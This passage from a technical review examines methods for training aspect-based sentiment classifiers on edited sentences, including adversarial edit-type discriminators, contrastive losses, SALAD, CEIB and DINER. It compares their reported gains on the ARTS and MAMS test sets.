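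How much this reveals about the edit type depends on how many changed opinions flip the label. Fei and colleagues do not report that number, and their 10,000 changed-opinion sentences include synonym replacements that keep the label. If half of them flip it, flips make up 19% of all synthetic sentences. A discriminator that answered "changed opinion" when the predictions differed and "rewritten background" otherwise would then be right 66% of the time instead of 47%. With the best probabilities for each case, its loss would be about 0.785 instead of 1.008.

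The same conflict appears in the error rates. If v looked the same for every edit type, any program that used v to detect label changes would report them equally often for every type. But the label actually changes in 50% of the changed opinions and in none of the other edits. A program that reported a change 20% of the time would be wrong on 20% of the label-preserving edits and on at least 30% of the changed opinions. The two error rates add up to at least 50% however often the program reports a change.

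At a weight of 0.6, training should resolve this conflict mostly in favour of accuracy. If the representations did not reveal which sentences had flipped labels, the classifier could do no better than give the original label a probability of 81%, and its average loss on the synthetic sentences would be at least 0.48. The discriminator's loss would rise by at most 0.22, or 0.13 after weighting. So the discriminator can probably still detect most flips at the end of training, and the adversarial term mainly affects pairs whose label stayed the same. Removing information about the edit type is appropriate for those pairs, since their correct label doesn't depend on it. Showing the discriminator only pairs with the same label would avoid the conflict, but Fei and colleagues do not try this.

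### What the discriminator adds to the score

The relevant comparison is between two versions of Fei and colleagues' own model that both train on the synthetic sentences, one with ordinary cross-entropy and one with the discriminator. The original training data is SemEval in both cases, and the figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs:

| Test | BERT, data only | BERT, with discriminator | No BERT, data only | No BERT, with discriminator |
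|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval restaurants | 87.15 | 87.53 | 83.13 | 83.52 |
| SemEval laptops | 80.28 | 80.85 | 76.85 | 77.12 |
| ARTS restaurants | 80.65 | 81.95 | 55.58 | 58.61 |
| ARTS laptops | 73.89 | 74.52 | 69.12 | 70.53 |
| MAMS | 62.37 | 63.07 | 55.34 | 56.12 |

The discriminator improves every result, but with BERT the gain is 1.3 points on ARTS restaurants and 0.7 points or less elsewhere. The synthetic data alone had already improved BERT by five to six points on ARTS and MAMS.

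The three-point gain without BERT probably comes from how Fei and colleagues score ARTS, which matches neither plain accuracy nor ARS. On the separate parts of the restaurant test, the model without BERT gained 1.18 points on reversed targets, 0.78 on reversed non-targets and 1.13 on added aspects. Pooling these parts with the original items gives a gain of about 0.9 points. The same calculation with BERT gives 0.7 points instead of 1.3.

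With BERT, the gain on reversed targets was 1.13 points, more than on any other type of edit. If the classifier had hidden label flips from the discriminator at the expense of accuracy, performance on reversed targets should have suffered. The result fits the estimate that the sentiment loss outweighs the adversarial loss when the two conflict.

The gains are small but consistent, so random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. Fei and colleagues also added the discriminator to six models without BERT, including their own. These models already used a contrastive loss, a separate method for using edited pairs. Accuracy rose for all six models on all five tests, and by 1.3 to 2.3 points on ARTS restaurants. When they trained the BERT model on MAMS instead of SemEval, the discriminator added 0.7 points on MAMS and 0.8 on ARTS.

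It is less clear whether the gains come from hiding the edit type. Fei and colleagues do not report the discriminator's accuracy or loss, so readers cannot compare them with 47% and 1.008. Their plot of the representations of ARTS sentences shows that adversarial training separates the three sentiments more clearly, but the edit type could still be easy to recover from the same vectors.

Three controls would help explain any gain in accuracy. One would keep both classifiers and the extra training steps but remove the discriminator, to measure the effect of the larger set-up alone. Another would give the discriminator random edit types. Any gain that remained would come from the disturbance, which can act as regularisation, rather than from what the classifier had learned about edits. The most informative control would reverse the sign, so that the classifiers helped the discriminator guess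 the edit type. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from learning about edits rather than hiding them.

### Information that survives the adversary

Other researchers have tested directly whether this kind of training removes information and found that it usually removes only part of it. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to guess the author's race, which was inferred from location and wording in the dataset. Half of the tweets came from each group, so chance was 50%. The adversary's accuracy fell to about that level during training and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data.

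Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the "attacker", on its output. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, yet it reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on new tweets. Without adversarial training, an attacker had reached 64.5%, so adversarial training removed much of the information but far from all of it. The same happened with the tweet writers' gender and age, where attackers reached 58.5% and 57.3% although the adversaries were near chance.

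One explanation is that the encoder only has to defeat its current adversary. It can encode the information in a form that this adversary can't detect, but that a new classifier can learn to detect once the encoder is fixed. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out a simpler explanation, that the encoder had removed the information only from the training examples, because attackers also recovered it from those.

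One of their experiments resembles the case of edit types more closely, because it made race correlate with sentiment in a similar way to how edit type correlates with label change in Fei and colleagues' data. In this experiment, 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group, and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. An attacker recovered race 73.5% of the time without an adversary and 60.6% with one, while accuracy on sentiment fell from 79.5% to 76.8%. Both the leak and the drop in accuracy were larger than one would want, and making the adversary bigger or giving it more weight only increased the leak.

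Belinkov and colleagues found that adversarial training removed even less information in natural language inference, where each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. On the SNLI dataset, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis is about 69% accurate, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. It relies on words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", which often appear in contradictions. Belinkov and colleagues added an adversary that predicts the label from the hypothesis alone and reversed its gradient. The adversary did badly, as intended, and ordinary accuracy fell only from 84.22% to 83.56%. But a new classifier trained on the frozen hypothesis vectors did almost as well as one trained on hypotheses from the start.

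The word vectors, which stayed fixed during training, may be part of the reason. A classifier reached 63.26% from the hypothesis alone even when the encoder had random weights. BERT's word vectors are also rich in information, although training can normally adjust them.

The size of the representation matters too. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, repeated the SNLI experiment with representations of different sizes and up to 20 adversaries at once. Afterwards, they trained 20 new classifiers on the frozen hypothesis vectors and recorded the best accuracy, in percent:

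| Entries in the vector | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65 | 44 | 42 | 44 |
| 512 | 65 | 52 | 45 | 44 |
| 1,024 | 66 | 58 | 53 | 52 |
| 2,048 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 53 |

A single adversary removed very little information from representations with 2,048 entries. Fei and colleagues use one discriminator on sentence representations with 1,368 entries, so a good deal of information about the edit type should survive. The table is only a rough guide, because the encoders and the information being removed differ.

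The classifiers in the table are linear, so they can only add up weighted entries. When Stacey and colleagues used ten linear adversaries on the largest vectors, a new linear classifier reached 56%, but a non-linear one reached 66%, the same as without any adversary. With non-linear adversaries, the non-linear classifier still reached 62%. A test of Fei and colleagues' method would therefore need new discriminators at least as powerful as the original, trained on frozen representations. It should also report label-preserving edits separately, because label flips will be visible in any accurate classifier. Chance accuracy at telling rewritten backgrounds from added aspects would be 76%, the share of the larger set.

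### Better transfer without clean removal

The method can still be useful when removal is incomplete. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues trained models on SNLI and tested them on 12 other datasets. The adversarially trained models did better than the ordinary model on nine. However, they chose the best settings separately for each test set, which favours the method, and most gains were below two points.

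One of the three exceptions, SNLI-hard, is hard to reconcile with the intended explanation. It consists of SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model that had stopped relying on the hypothesis alone should do better on it, but accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Stacey and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the gains elsewhere came from removing the bias or from the disturbance caused by adversarial training. The same doubt applies to the gains from the type discriminator.

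Stacey and colleagues found less bias in the representations and better transfer with 20 adversaries. Accuracy on SNLI-hard rose by 1.6 points over the ordinary model, a statistically significant gain. The 1.1-point gain with one adversary could be due to chance. Across 13 test sets, including SNLI itself, the average gain was 2.5 points with 20 adversaries and 1.6 with one. Most of the 2.5-point gain comes from two sets with very low starting accuracy, which gained 12.2 and 13.5 points. The other 11 sets gained 0.6 points on average.

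The method works best when the shortcut and the real signal are separate. Belinkov and colleagues built a toy dataset in which the premise and hypothesis are letters, and the answer is "true" if their first letters match. In the training data, they added the letter "c" to every hypothesis with a true answer. An ordinary model relied on the "c" and scored 50% on test data without the "c". A model trained with a strong enough adversary scored 100%, because it could ignore the "c" and still get the answer from the first letters. A label flip is different because the evidence that the opinion changed is also the evidence for the new label.

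### When the groups have different labels

Research on domain adaptation has turned this kind of conflict into a theorem. The source domain has labels and the target domain has none, like the film and book reviews of Ganin and colleagues. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, consider tasks with two labels and prove that

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)², provided that d_Y ≥ d_Z

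Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on the source and target domains. The distance d_Y measures how much the label proportions differ between the domains, and d_Z measures how much the representations differ. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If training makes the representations identical, d_Z is zero, and ε_S + ε_T must be at least d_Y²/2.

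The theorem covers label flips if we treat label-preserving edits and changed opinions as the two "domains", and whether the sentiment changed as the label. If the sentiment flips in half of the changed opinions, d_Y is about 0.56, and the errors on the two domains must add up to at least 16%. This bound is weaker than the 50% from the direct argument above, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

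Equal label proportions do not guarantee success either. In another of their examples, the source points lie between −1 and 0 and are positive in the upper half, while the target points lie between 1 and 2 and are positive in the lower half. A rule that labels points between −½ and 1½ as positive classifies all of them correctly. If both groups are shifted onto the interval from 0 to 1, they overlap perfectly and no discriminator can tell them apart, but every position is then positive in one domain and negative in the other. Any rule is therefore right about each position in only one domain, so its error rates in the two domains always add up to 100%.

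Zhao and colleagues also used gradient reversal to train networks to recognise handwritten and photographed digits from three datasets with different proportions of each digit. Target-domain accuracy rose quickly for about ten iterations, then slowly declined while source-domain accuracy kept rising. This suggests that more adversarial training isn't always better for the type discriminator either, and that the adversarial weight and the stopping point are each worth testing separately.

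Later work by some of the same researchers puts the conclusion more strongly. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that seek invariance and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when the label proportions differ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that full invariance is too strict a requirement, and gives examples in which plain training on the source domain does better. These results count against complete invariance, but they leave room for a weak adversary that removes some unwanted information and stops before it harms the main task, which may describe a discriminator with a weight of 0.6.

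### Discriminators that separate real from generated inputs

A discriminator can also learn to tell real inputs from artificial ones. Hochstenbach, Frasincar and Truşcǎ, in *Adversarial Training for a Hybrid Approach to Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to produce artificial examples that pass as real. Their classifier labels each input as negative, neutral, positive or fake.

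The generator turns 100 random numbers into a vector like the one that the classifier's last layer normally receives. It produces vectors instead of sentences because its outputs have a fixed size, while real sentences vary in length, so the discriminator might recognize fake sentences by length alone. Each training step uses 20 real and 20 fake examples, and the generator learns only at every third step so that neither network becomes much stronger than the other.

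In Hochstenbach and colleagues' method, the generator tries to deceive the classifier, which tries to recognise the artificial inputs. Fei and colleagues' classifiers, by contrast, try to conceal something from their discriminator. Hochstenbach and colleagues expect the artificial inputs to teach the classifier more exactly what makes an example positive or negative. They compare this to showing a bicycle to a child who has learned to recognise cars by their tyres.

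Their full system first applies hand-written rules and uses the neural network only when the rules give no clear answer. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.5% on SemEval 2015 restaurant reviews and from 84.4% to 87.3% on those from 2016. The network alone improved by 1.5 and 7.6 points. The 2016 gains partly reflect a weak baseline. Hochstenbach and colleagues got 84.4% when they reran the earlier system, but its developers had reported 87.0%, only 0.3 points below the new result. The study also included no tests with edited sentences, so the results don't show whether the classifier became less sensitive to context.

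One could also train a discriminator to tell original sentences from synthetic ones, and train the classifier to make it fail. This would target the artifacts that all synthetic sentences share, which the edit-type discriminator does not target. But the label distributions would again differ, because about 60% of the original restaurant items are positive and each flip of a positive item adds a negative or neutral one to the synthetic data. Comparing original and synthetic sentences only within the same label would remove that difference. This is close to Zhao and colleagues' recommendation to align representations label by label across domains.

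## Other ways to train on edited pairs

The type discriminator uses the kind of edit that produced a synthetic sentence. Contrastive methods base their loss on whether the two sentences in an edited pair share a label. Other methods need no edited pairs, so they are a useful baseline for measuring how much the pairs contribute.

### Contrastive learning within and across aspects

Contrastive learning adjusts the distances between representations. Fei and colleagues compare each original sentence with three kinds of synthetic sentence:

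| Synthetic sentence | Label | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion about the target replaced by a synonym | Same | Pulls it closer to the original |
| Opinion about the target reversed | Different | Pushes it away |
| Other aspects added | Same | Pushes it away |

Let X be the original, Xⱼ⁺ the sentences to pull closer and Xₖ⁻ the sentences to push away. The loss is

L = −Σⱼ log [ exp(sim(X, Xⱼ⁺)/μ) / Σₖ exp(sim(X, Xₖ⁻)/μ) ]

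Here, sim is the cosine similarity of two representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The constant μ, called the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose μ is 0.5, the synonym sentence has a similarity of 0.9, and the only reversed sentence has a similarity of 0.6. The loss is then −0.6. If training lowers the reversed sentence's similarity to −0.2, the loss falls to −2.2.

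The usual form of this loss also includes the positive pair in the denominator, so it levels off near zero once the sentences are well separated. Fei and colleagues leave that pair out, so their loss keeps falling below zero until the representations point in opposite directions.

Pushing an edited sentence away from the original is reasonable when the edit reverses the opinion, as in the "intra-aspect" loss. The "inter-aspect" loss uses the same formula to push away sentences with added aspects, which have the same label as the original. For example, it pushes "The seafoods here are the best ever" away from the same sentence with "except the noisy ambient" at the end, although both praise the seafood. The divergence term of Liu and colleagues does nearly the opposite, since it pulls the predictions for such a pair together. The two aims are compatible in principle, because two representations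 can be far apart and still lead to the same label. But Fei and colleagues do not report whether the added-aspect sentences work better as positives, which would be worth testing.

They apply both losses to the final representation (with a weight of 0.3) and to the pooled output of the grammatical layer (0.2). This gives four terms, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy, which suggests that even the inter-aspect loss helps.

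The table compares training objectives for their BERT model, trained on SemEval data. All rows except the first use the same synthetic sentences.

| Training | ARTS restaurants | ARTS laptops | MAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, cross-entropy | 75.01 | 68.78 | 57.03 |
| Synthetic data, cross-entropy | 80.65 | 73.89 | 62.37 |
| With contrastive losses | 81.42 | 74.36 | 63.24 |
| With discriminator | 81.95 | 74.52 | 63.07 |
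| With both | 82.38 | 75.65 | 63.58 |

On ARTS restaurants, the contrastive losses alone add 0.77 points and the discriminator alone adds 1.30. Together they add 1.73, so the contrastive losses add 0.43 points to a model that already has the discriminator. On laptops the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, and on MAMS it is smaller. Differences this small make it hard to tell whether the classifier learns the same thing from both methods.

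Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Cross-Channel Data Augmentation Framework for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, also found a small benefit from contrastive training. Their method, C3DA, uses the language model T5 to write sentences with a new aspect and an opposite sentiment, then adds a contrastive loss. Removing that loss lowered scores on ordinary test sets by about 0.3 points. Removing a filter that discards sentences with uncertain predicted labels lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.0 points, so the choice of sentences mattered more than the contrastive loss.

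### SALAD: masked words and reversed labels

*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies contrastive learning to labels for whole texts. It trains the model to represent a sentence similarly to a copy in which some words that seem not to affect the label are masked. To find such words, it deletes one part of speech at a time from the texts and measures how much accuracy a trained classifier loses. On film reviews, deleting all nouns lowered accuracy by 4.36 points, adjectives by 2.48 and pronouns by 0.22. *SALAD* treats a part of speech as irrelevant if deleting it lowers accuracy by less than one point. Training masks a few random words from these parts of speech, with a new selection in every pass through the data.

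GPT-4o-mini writes the sentences to push away by changing a few words to reverse the label. For example, "For an inexpensive chili it is good, and well worth the buy" becomes "not great, and not worth the buy". If d⁺ is the distance from the original to the masked copy, d⁻ the distance to the reversed copy and m a fixed margin, the contrastive loss is

L = max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + m)

With d⁺ = 0.3, d⁻ = 0.5 and m = 0.4, the loss is 0.2. If d⁺ and m stay fixed, the loss falls to zero once d⁻ reaches 0.7, and it no longer pushes d⁻ higher. Training minimises a weighted sum of this contrastive loss and cross-entropy. The contrastive loss gets 90% of the weight for film reviews and natural language inference, and 30% for sexism detection.

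Sorting words by part of speech is a crude way to find spurious ones. Bae and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to treat the name "Spielberg" as praise. But their method counts nouns as relevant in every dataset, so it never masks that name. Only the reversed copies can correct this shortcut, because they keep the name but change the label.

The next table gives accuracy in percent for four versions of the training. "Same source" is the average over original test items and human-written counterfactuals, and "other sources" covers different datasets.

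| Training | Film sentiment, same source | Film sentiment, other sources | Inference, same source | Inference, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed copies, cross-entropy only | 92.42 | 89.59 | 71.35 | 68.78 |
| Contrastive, positives with random word edits | 94.98 | 91.45 | 79.05 | 73.84 |
| Contrastive, positives reworded by GPT | 94.88 | 91.86 | 78.70 | 72.51 |
| Contrastive, positives with masked words | 94.84 | 92.15 | 84.65 | 74.49 |

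The contrastive versions do better everywhere, by two to three points on sentiment and by much more on inference. However, they differ from the first row in both their loss and their use of label-preserving copies. Training on both kinds of copy with cross-entropy alone would separate the two effects. The type of positive example makes little difference on sentiment but a difference of more than five points on same-source inference.

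Contrastive learning without reversed copies was much less useful. One baseline pulls together all texts with the same label. Compared with ordinary training, it raised average accuracy over all tests slightly for film sentiment, from 88.16% to 88.94%, but lowered it for inference, from 76.16% to 68.89%. On sexist sentences and their rewritten counterparts, accuracy fell from 49.23% to 22.56%. This makes sense if texts with the same label also share spurious features, because pulling them together doesn't train the classifier to ignore those features. A reversed copy keeps most of the spurious features but changes the label, so the classifier can't use those features to tell it from the original.

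### CEIB: counterfactuals and an information bottleneck

An information bottleneck trains a representation z to retain what predicts the label y and discard everything else about the input x. If I denotes mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, the aim is to minimise

β I(x; z) − I(z; y)

where β sets how strongly training compresses the input. Spurious features also predict the label in the training data, so compression alone gives no reason to discard them. Chang, Yang and colleagues, in *Counterfactual-Enhanced Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, therefore add counterfactual examples and call the result CEIB.

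One method masks 30% to 80% of the words in a training sentence and uses T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to fill the gaps so that the sentence expresses a different sentiment towards the aspect. T5-XXL generates ten candidates per sentence. For each new label, a BERT classifier trained on the original data picks the candidate it assigns to that label most confidently. This classifier can share the shortcuts of the classifier being trained, so it may pick sentences whose new label is wrong.

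CEIB then pairs an original sentence with a counterfactual x̄ that has the same aspect and label but comes from a different sentence, rather than with the original's own reversed copy. For example, a sentence that praises the service could be paired with a complaint about the service that T5 has turned into praise.

Mutual information is too hard to compute directly, so Chang and colleagues approximate it. Written out, their final loss is

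L = −log p(y | x) + α Σ p(c | x) log [p(c | x) / p(c | x̄)] + β (‖z‖² + ‖z̄‖²), with the sum over the three labels c

CEIB's middle term is written as a difference of two entropies, but it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Liu and colleagues use for sentences with added aspects. Both methods penalise the classifier for making different predictions on two sentences with the same label. The sentences in a CEIB pair differ by far more than one edit, so the classifier has to find what two quite different contexts have in common.

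The last term is meant to compress the representations, but it penalises only their length. Halving every entry of z would cut that penalty by three quarters without losing any information, because the next layer could double its weights. In the general method, z also contains random noise, so a shorter vector carries less information, but Chang and colleagues set the noise to zero. The benefit of CEIB therefore probably comes from the divergence term rather than from a real bottleneck.

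On ARTS, CEIB reached 80.00% accuracy for restaurants and 69.18% for laptops, compared with 57.81% and 58.02% for the BERT baseline. That baseline is suspiciously weak, since the BERT model that Wu and colleagues retrained scored 78.56% and 70.43% on the same test sets. Compared with their model, CEIB would be 1.44 points ahead on restaurants and 1.25 points behind on laptops.

Chang and colleagues tested the parts of CEIB only on ordinary test sets. On laptops, BERT scored 77.59% without the generated sentences and 77.43% when trained on them with plain cross-entropy. The new loss reached 80.94% with partner sentences drawn from the original data, and the full method reached 82.92%. The loss contributed more than the generated sentences on these tests, but it is unknown whether this also holds on ARTS.

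### Removing what the aspect's name predicts

A classifier can also do fairly well on the SemEval data by learning which aspect names go with praise. Two methods address this shortcut without using any sentences in which an opinion has been changed.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (*Aspect Is Not You Need*, 2022) replace the aspect with a neutral placeholder, so that "I had a delicious shrimp" becomes a sentence about a delicious something. A contrastive loss pulls each sentence towards its own placeholder copy and pushes it away from the copies of other sentences in the batch. They also replace cross-entropy with a loss that requires a larger margin between positive and negative (0.6) than between either and neutral (0.4).

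The method, called NADS, raised BERT's ARS from 54.82% to 64.55% on restaurants and from 50.94% to 58.77% on laptops. Xing and colleagues published the starting scores. Wu and colleagues' BERT model had an ARS of 57.86% on restaurants, which would make the gain there about seven points instead of ten. When Cao and colleagues added NADS to a stronger model that uses grammatical links, ARS rose by only 2.6 points on restaurants and 2.8 on laptops.

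The placeholder removes any prejudice about the aspect by hiding its name, but it also marks where the target is in the sentence. When they added NADS to a model that encodes the sentence and the aspect separately, its restaurant ARS was just 26.61%. The same trained model scored 60.00% when they put the placeholder into the test sentences too. The size of this increase suggests that marking the target's position helps, in line with the earlier finding that models with information about the aspect's position are more robust.

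Wu and colleagues use causal adjustment instead of a contrastive loss. Their model, DINER, has three branches, which score the labels from the aspect alone, from the review alone and from both together. During training, the model adds the three scores, with the first two limited to between −1 and 1. At test time, it subtracts the effect of the aspect alone. Suppose the other two branches together give 1.0 to "positive" and 1.2 to "negative", and the aspect branch adds 0.6 to "positive" and 0.1 to "negative" because reviewers usually praise this aspect. The total favours "positive" by 1.6 to 1.3, but subtracting the aspect branch's scores changes the answer to "negative".

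Because the scores are added, the subtraction cancels the aspect branch, apart from a constant. Any benefit from the branch must therefore come from its effect on training. There, it can account for the link between names and labels, which reduces the pressure on the other branches to learn that link.

For the review branch, DINER uses a "backdoor adjustment". If C is the context in which an opinion R appears and L is the label, the adjusted probability is

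P(L | do(R)) = Σ P(L | R, c) P(c), with the sum over contexts c

The adjustment formula weights each context by how common it is overall, instead of how often it accompanies a given opinion. Suppose that 70% of contexts are cheerful and 30% are gloomy, and that an opinion leads to a positive label 90% of the time in cheerful contexts and 50% in gloomy ones. The adjusted probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, even if the opinion nearly always appears in cheerful reviews. Nobody can list all contexts, so DINER estimates a context vector from the network's lower layers and subtracts it from the review's vector. This only roughly approximates the formula, so the method's success or failure is weak evidence about the causal theory behind it.

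With BERT, DINER raised accuracy on ARTS from 78.56% to 80.69% for restaurants and from 70.43% to 72.56% for laptops. ARS rose by a little over four points in both domains. With RoBERTa, the largest gain on restaurants was on reversed targets, from 64.06% to 70.69%. A classifier that relies on the aspect's name should fail on these examples. DINER improved results on every type of edit. Liu and colleagues gained more on reversed targets by training on them, but lost accuracy elsewhere.

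Some of DINER's success depends on details unrelated to causality. Multiplying the branch scores instead of adding them lowered restaurant accuracy from 82.46% to 61.36%. Aliyu, Chibuike and colleagues (2025) also got mixed results with DINER in *When Distributions Shifts*. They trained three multilingual encoders on SemEval reviews machine-translated into African languages. In the five languages they report, DINER raised ordinary accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points with every encoder. But on tests with edited sentences or a change of language, one encoder lost six to seven points in all five languages. Translation errors may explain part of this, since DINER needs the aspect's position in each sentence.

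### Penalties for counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues show how to train a classifier without edited pairs towards counterfactual invariance, which means that changing Z never changes the classifier's output. Each text only needs a label for Z, such as the genre of the film under review. Ordinary data doesn't include the same review written about a different genre, so they derive statistical patterns that an invariant classifier's outputs must show on such data, and penalise departures from them.

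The right pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. A film's star rating belongs to the second kind, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the review. The number of readers who vote a product review helpful belongs to the first, because they vote after reading it. With two values of Z and two labels, the penalties are:

| Causal structure | Penalty |
|---|---|
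| Text causes label, and a common cause links Z and the label | D(f when Z = 0, f when Z = 1) |
| Label causes text | The same distance, computed separately for each true label and added up |

D is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The first penalty encourages predictions to have the same distribution for every value of Z, and the second encourages this only among texts with the same label. Fairness researchers call these conditions demographic parity and equalised odds. The second penalty is also right in some cases where the text causes the label but the label is linked to Z because of how people selected the data.

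When the label causes the text, the first penalty can penalize correct predictions. Suppose that 80% of horror reviews and 40% of comedy reviews in a dataset are positive. A perfect classifier predicts "positive" twice as often for horror, so the first penalty is above zero. The second penalty compares positive horror reviews only with positive comedy reviews, so it is zero for this classifier.

The second penalty can be just as wrong for helpfulness votes. Suppose that half of all reviews are detailed, half are cheerful, and the two properties are unrelated. Buyers of some products both write more cheerfully and vote more generously, with these results:

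| Review | Share voted helpful |
|---|---|
| Detailed and cheerful | 90% |
| Detailed and gloomy | 60% |
| Brief and cheerful | 50% |
| Brief and gloomy | 10% |

A classifier that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review does not use cheerfulness. But among the reviews voted helpful, 64% of the cheerful ones and 86% of the gloomy ones are detailed, because gloomy reviews needed the detail to win votes. The second penalty would penalize the classifier for this difference and push it away from invariance.

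For aspect-based sentiment analysis, the second penalty seems the better choice, with the opinion about a non-target aspect as Z. People who liked the burgers often liked the fries too, so even a perfect classifier will predict praise for the burgers more often when the reviewer liked the fries. The SemEval data already contain the necessary labels for sentences with several aspects. But according to Fei and colleagues, 80% of SemEval sentences have either one aspect or several with the same sentiment, so some of the groups to compare would be small.

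Veitch and colleagues point out that a penalty of zero does not prove invariance, because the penalty compares groups of texts rather than individual texts. If changing the genre raised the scores of half the reviews and lowered the scores of the other half by the same amount, the two groups could have identical score distributions even though every prediction depended on genre. Edited pairs avoid this problem because a program can compare the two predictions in each pair directly, but someone has to produce the edits and label them correctly.

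### Why small vector shifts do not cover a rewritten clause

The worst-case shifts of Miyato and colleagues also need no edited sentences. For word vectors s with gradient g and a harmful shift r of small size ε, the loss after the shift is approximately

−log p(y | s + r) ≈ −log p(y | s) + ε ‖g‖

Training on shifted vectors therefore amounts to penalizing the length of the gradient. This makes the classifier's output change slowly when a training sentence's vector moves a small distance in any direction.

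A classifier can withstand small shifts in the word vectors and still respond only to the overall tone of a sentence. For example, a classifier that adds 1 for each word of praise and subtracts 1 for each complaint gives "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" a score of 2. A slight shift in the vectors might lower that to 1.9, which is still positive. Adding three complaints lowers it to −1, so the classifier wrongly labels the opinion of the burgers as negative. Shifting the existing vectors cannot reproduce this edit, because the edit adds words.

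Edits that keep the length the same also move a sentence much farther than the shifts can. Suppose that word vectors have 256 entries, each with a variance of 1. Two unrelated words are then about √512 ≈ 22.6 apart, and replacing three words moves the sentence by about √3 × 22.6 ≈ 39. With an assumed ε of 5, the shifts used in training reach only about an eighth of that distance.

Raising ε to 39 would not solve the problem, because every sentence that differs from the original by one word would then be within range, including the one in which "tasty" has become "terrible". The classifier would be trained to label that sentence "positive" as well. Correctly labeled edited pairs distinguish edits that preserve the label from edits that change it, which distance between vectors does not do.

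The small gains that Karimi and colleagues measured on ordinary aspect tests neither support nor rule out a benefit on edited sentences.

### Which objective helps most

Published scores are a poor guide to the best objective, because the baselines differ more than the methods do. All of these figures are accuracies that the papers report for ARTS restaurants with BERT:

| Method | Plain BERT in the same paper | Full method | Difference |
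|---|---|---|---|
| CEIB | 57.81 | 80.00 | 22.19 |
| Synthetic data, contrastive losses and discriminator | 66.23 | 82.38 | 16.15 |
| DINER | 78.56 | 80.69 | 2.13 |

The full methods score within 2.4 points of each other, but the plain BERT models are more than 20 points apart, and the reported gain is larger where the baseline is weaker. Even the final scores do not give a reliable ranking, because the middle row also includes a different network design and Fei and colleagues seem to calculate ARTS accuracy differently.

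Comparisons within a paper are more informative than comparisons between papers. Fei and colleagues kept the network and the synthetic sentences fixed, and found that the data added 5.6 points on ARTS restaurants while the two extra objectives together added 1.7. Liu and colleagues found the reverse with RoBERTa-large. The added sentences alone did not improve ARS on restaurants, but adding the divergence term raised it by four points. The value of an objective therefore seems to depend on the encoder and the kind of edit in the data.

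The evidence for using pairs with known labels is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of comparing them. SALAD's baselines with a contrastive loss but no reversed copies did badly, and vector shifts cannot represent a reversal. Only Fei and colleagues directly compare the contrastive losses with the discriminator, and the discriminator scores 0.53 points higher on ARTS restaurants and 0.17 lower on MAMS. A fair ranking would need the same sentences, the same encoder and equal tuning effort for each loss, with separate scores for reversed targets and for edits that keep the label.

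## What the gains on aspect test sets show

The largest published gains on ARTS come from the simplest method. Xing and colleagues applied their three edits to the SemEval training sentences, added the edited sentences to the original data and trained their nine models as before. BERT's ARS rose from 54.82% to 74.82% on restaurants and from 50.94% to 65.67% on laptops. All nine models improved in both domains, by an average of 26 points on restaurants and 28 on laptops. Training on MAMS instead of the SemEval restaurant data raised the average restaurant ARS by less than eight points.

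Fei and colleagues tested their synthetic sentences on 17 models. These are the average gains, in points, over training on the SemEval data alone:

| Test | Ten models without BERT | Seven models with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restaurants | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary laptops | 2.85 | 1.15 |
| ARTS restaurants | 9.08 | 6.61 |
| ARTS laptops | 9.30 | 5.84 |
| MAMS | 10.35 | 5.07 |

Every model improved on every test. Wang, Ding and colleagues, whose program writes sentences with several aspects, also report a gain of only about one point on ordinary tests. The gains are small where overall tone is usually enough and large where it isn't, which is what we would expect if synthetic sentences teach a classifier to connect each opinion with its aspect. But on ARTS, a classifier that had only become familiar with the edits would show the same pattern.

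### Training and test edits from one program

Xing and colleagues edited the training and test sentences with the same program, so both sets contain the same kinds of reversals and attached endings. The program collects the endings from "the entire dataset", so a phrase such as "service is severely slow" may appear in both sets.

The sentiment of an ending always differs from the target's, so the ending also narrows down the possible labels. An ending with a complaint rules out "negative", and one with both praise and a complaint leaves only "neutral". A classifier can learn this rule, or learn to ignore whatever follows the last "but", without getting better at linking opinions to aspects.

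Xing and colleagues have another explanation for why generated data worked better than MAMS. They write that their generated sentences cover all possible changes to the non-target aspects, which a natural dataset may not do. But the sentences cover only the changes that their program can make, and ARTS contains no others.

Label proportions may also put MAMS at a disadvantage. By Fei and colleagues' counts, 45% of the MAMS training items are neutral, compared with 13% of the items in ARTS restaurants. A model trained on MAMS may therefore predict "neutral" too often on ARTS.

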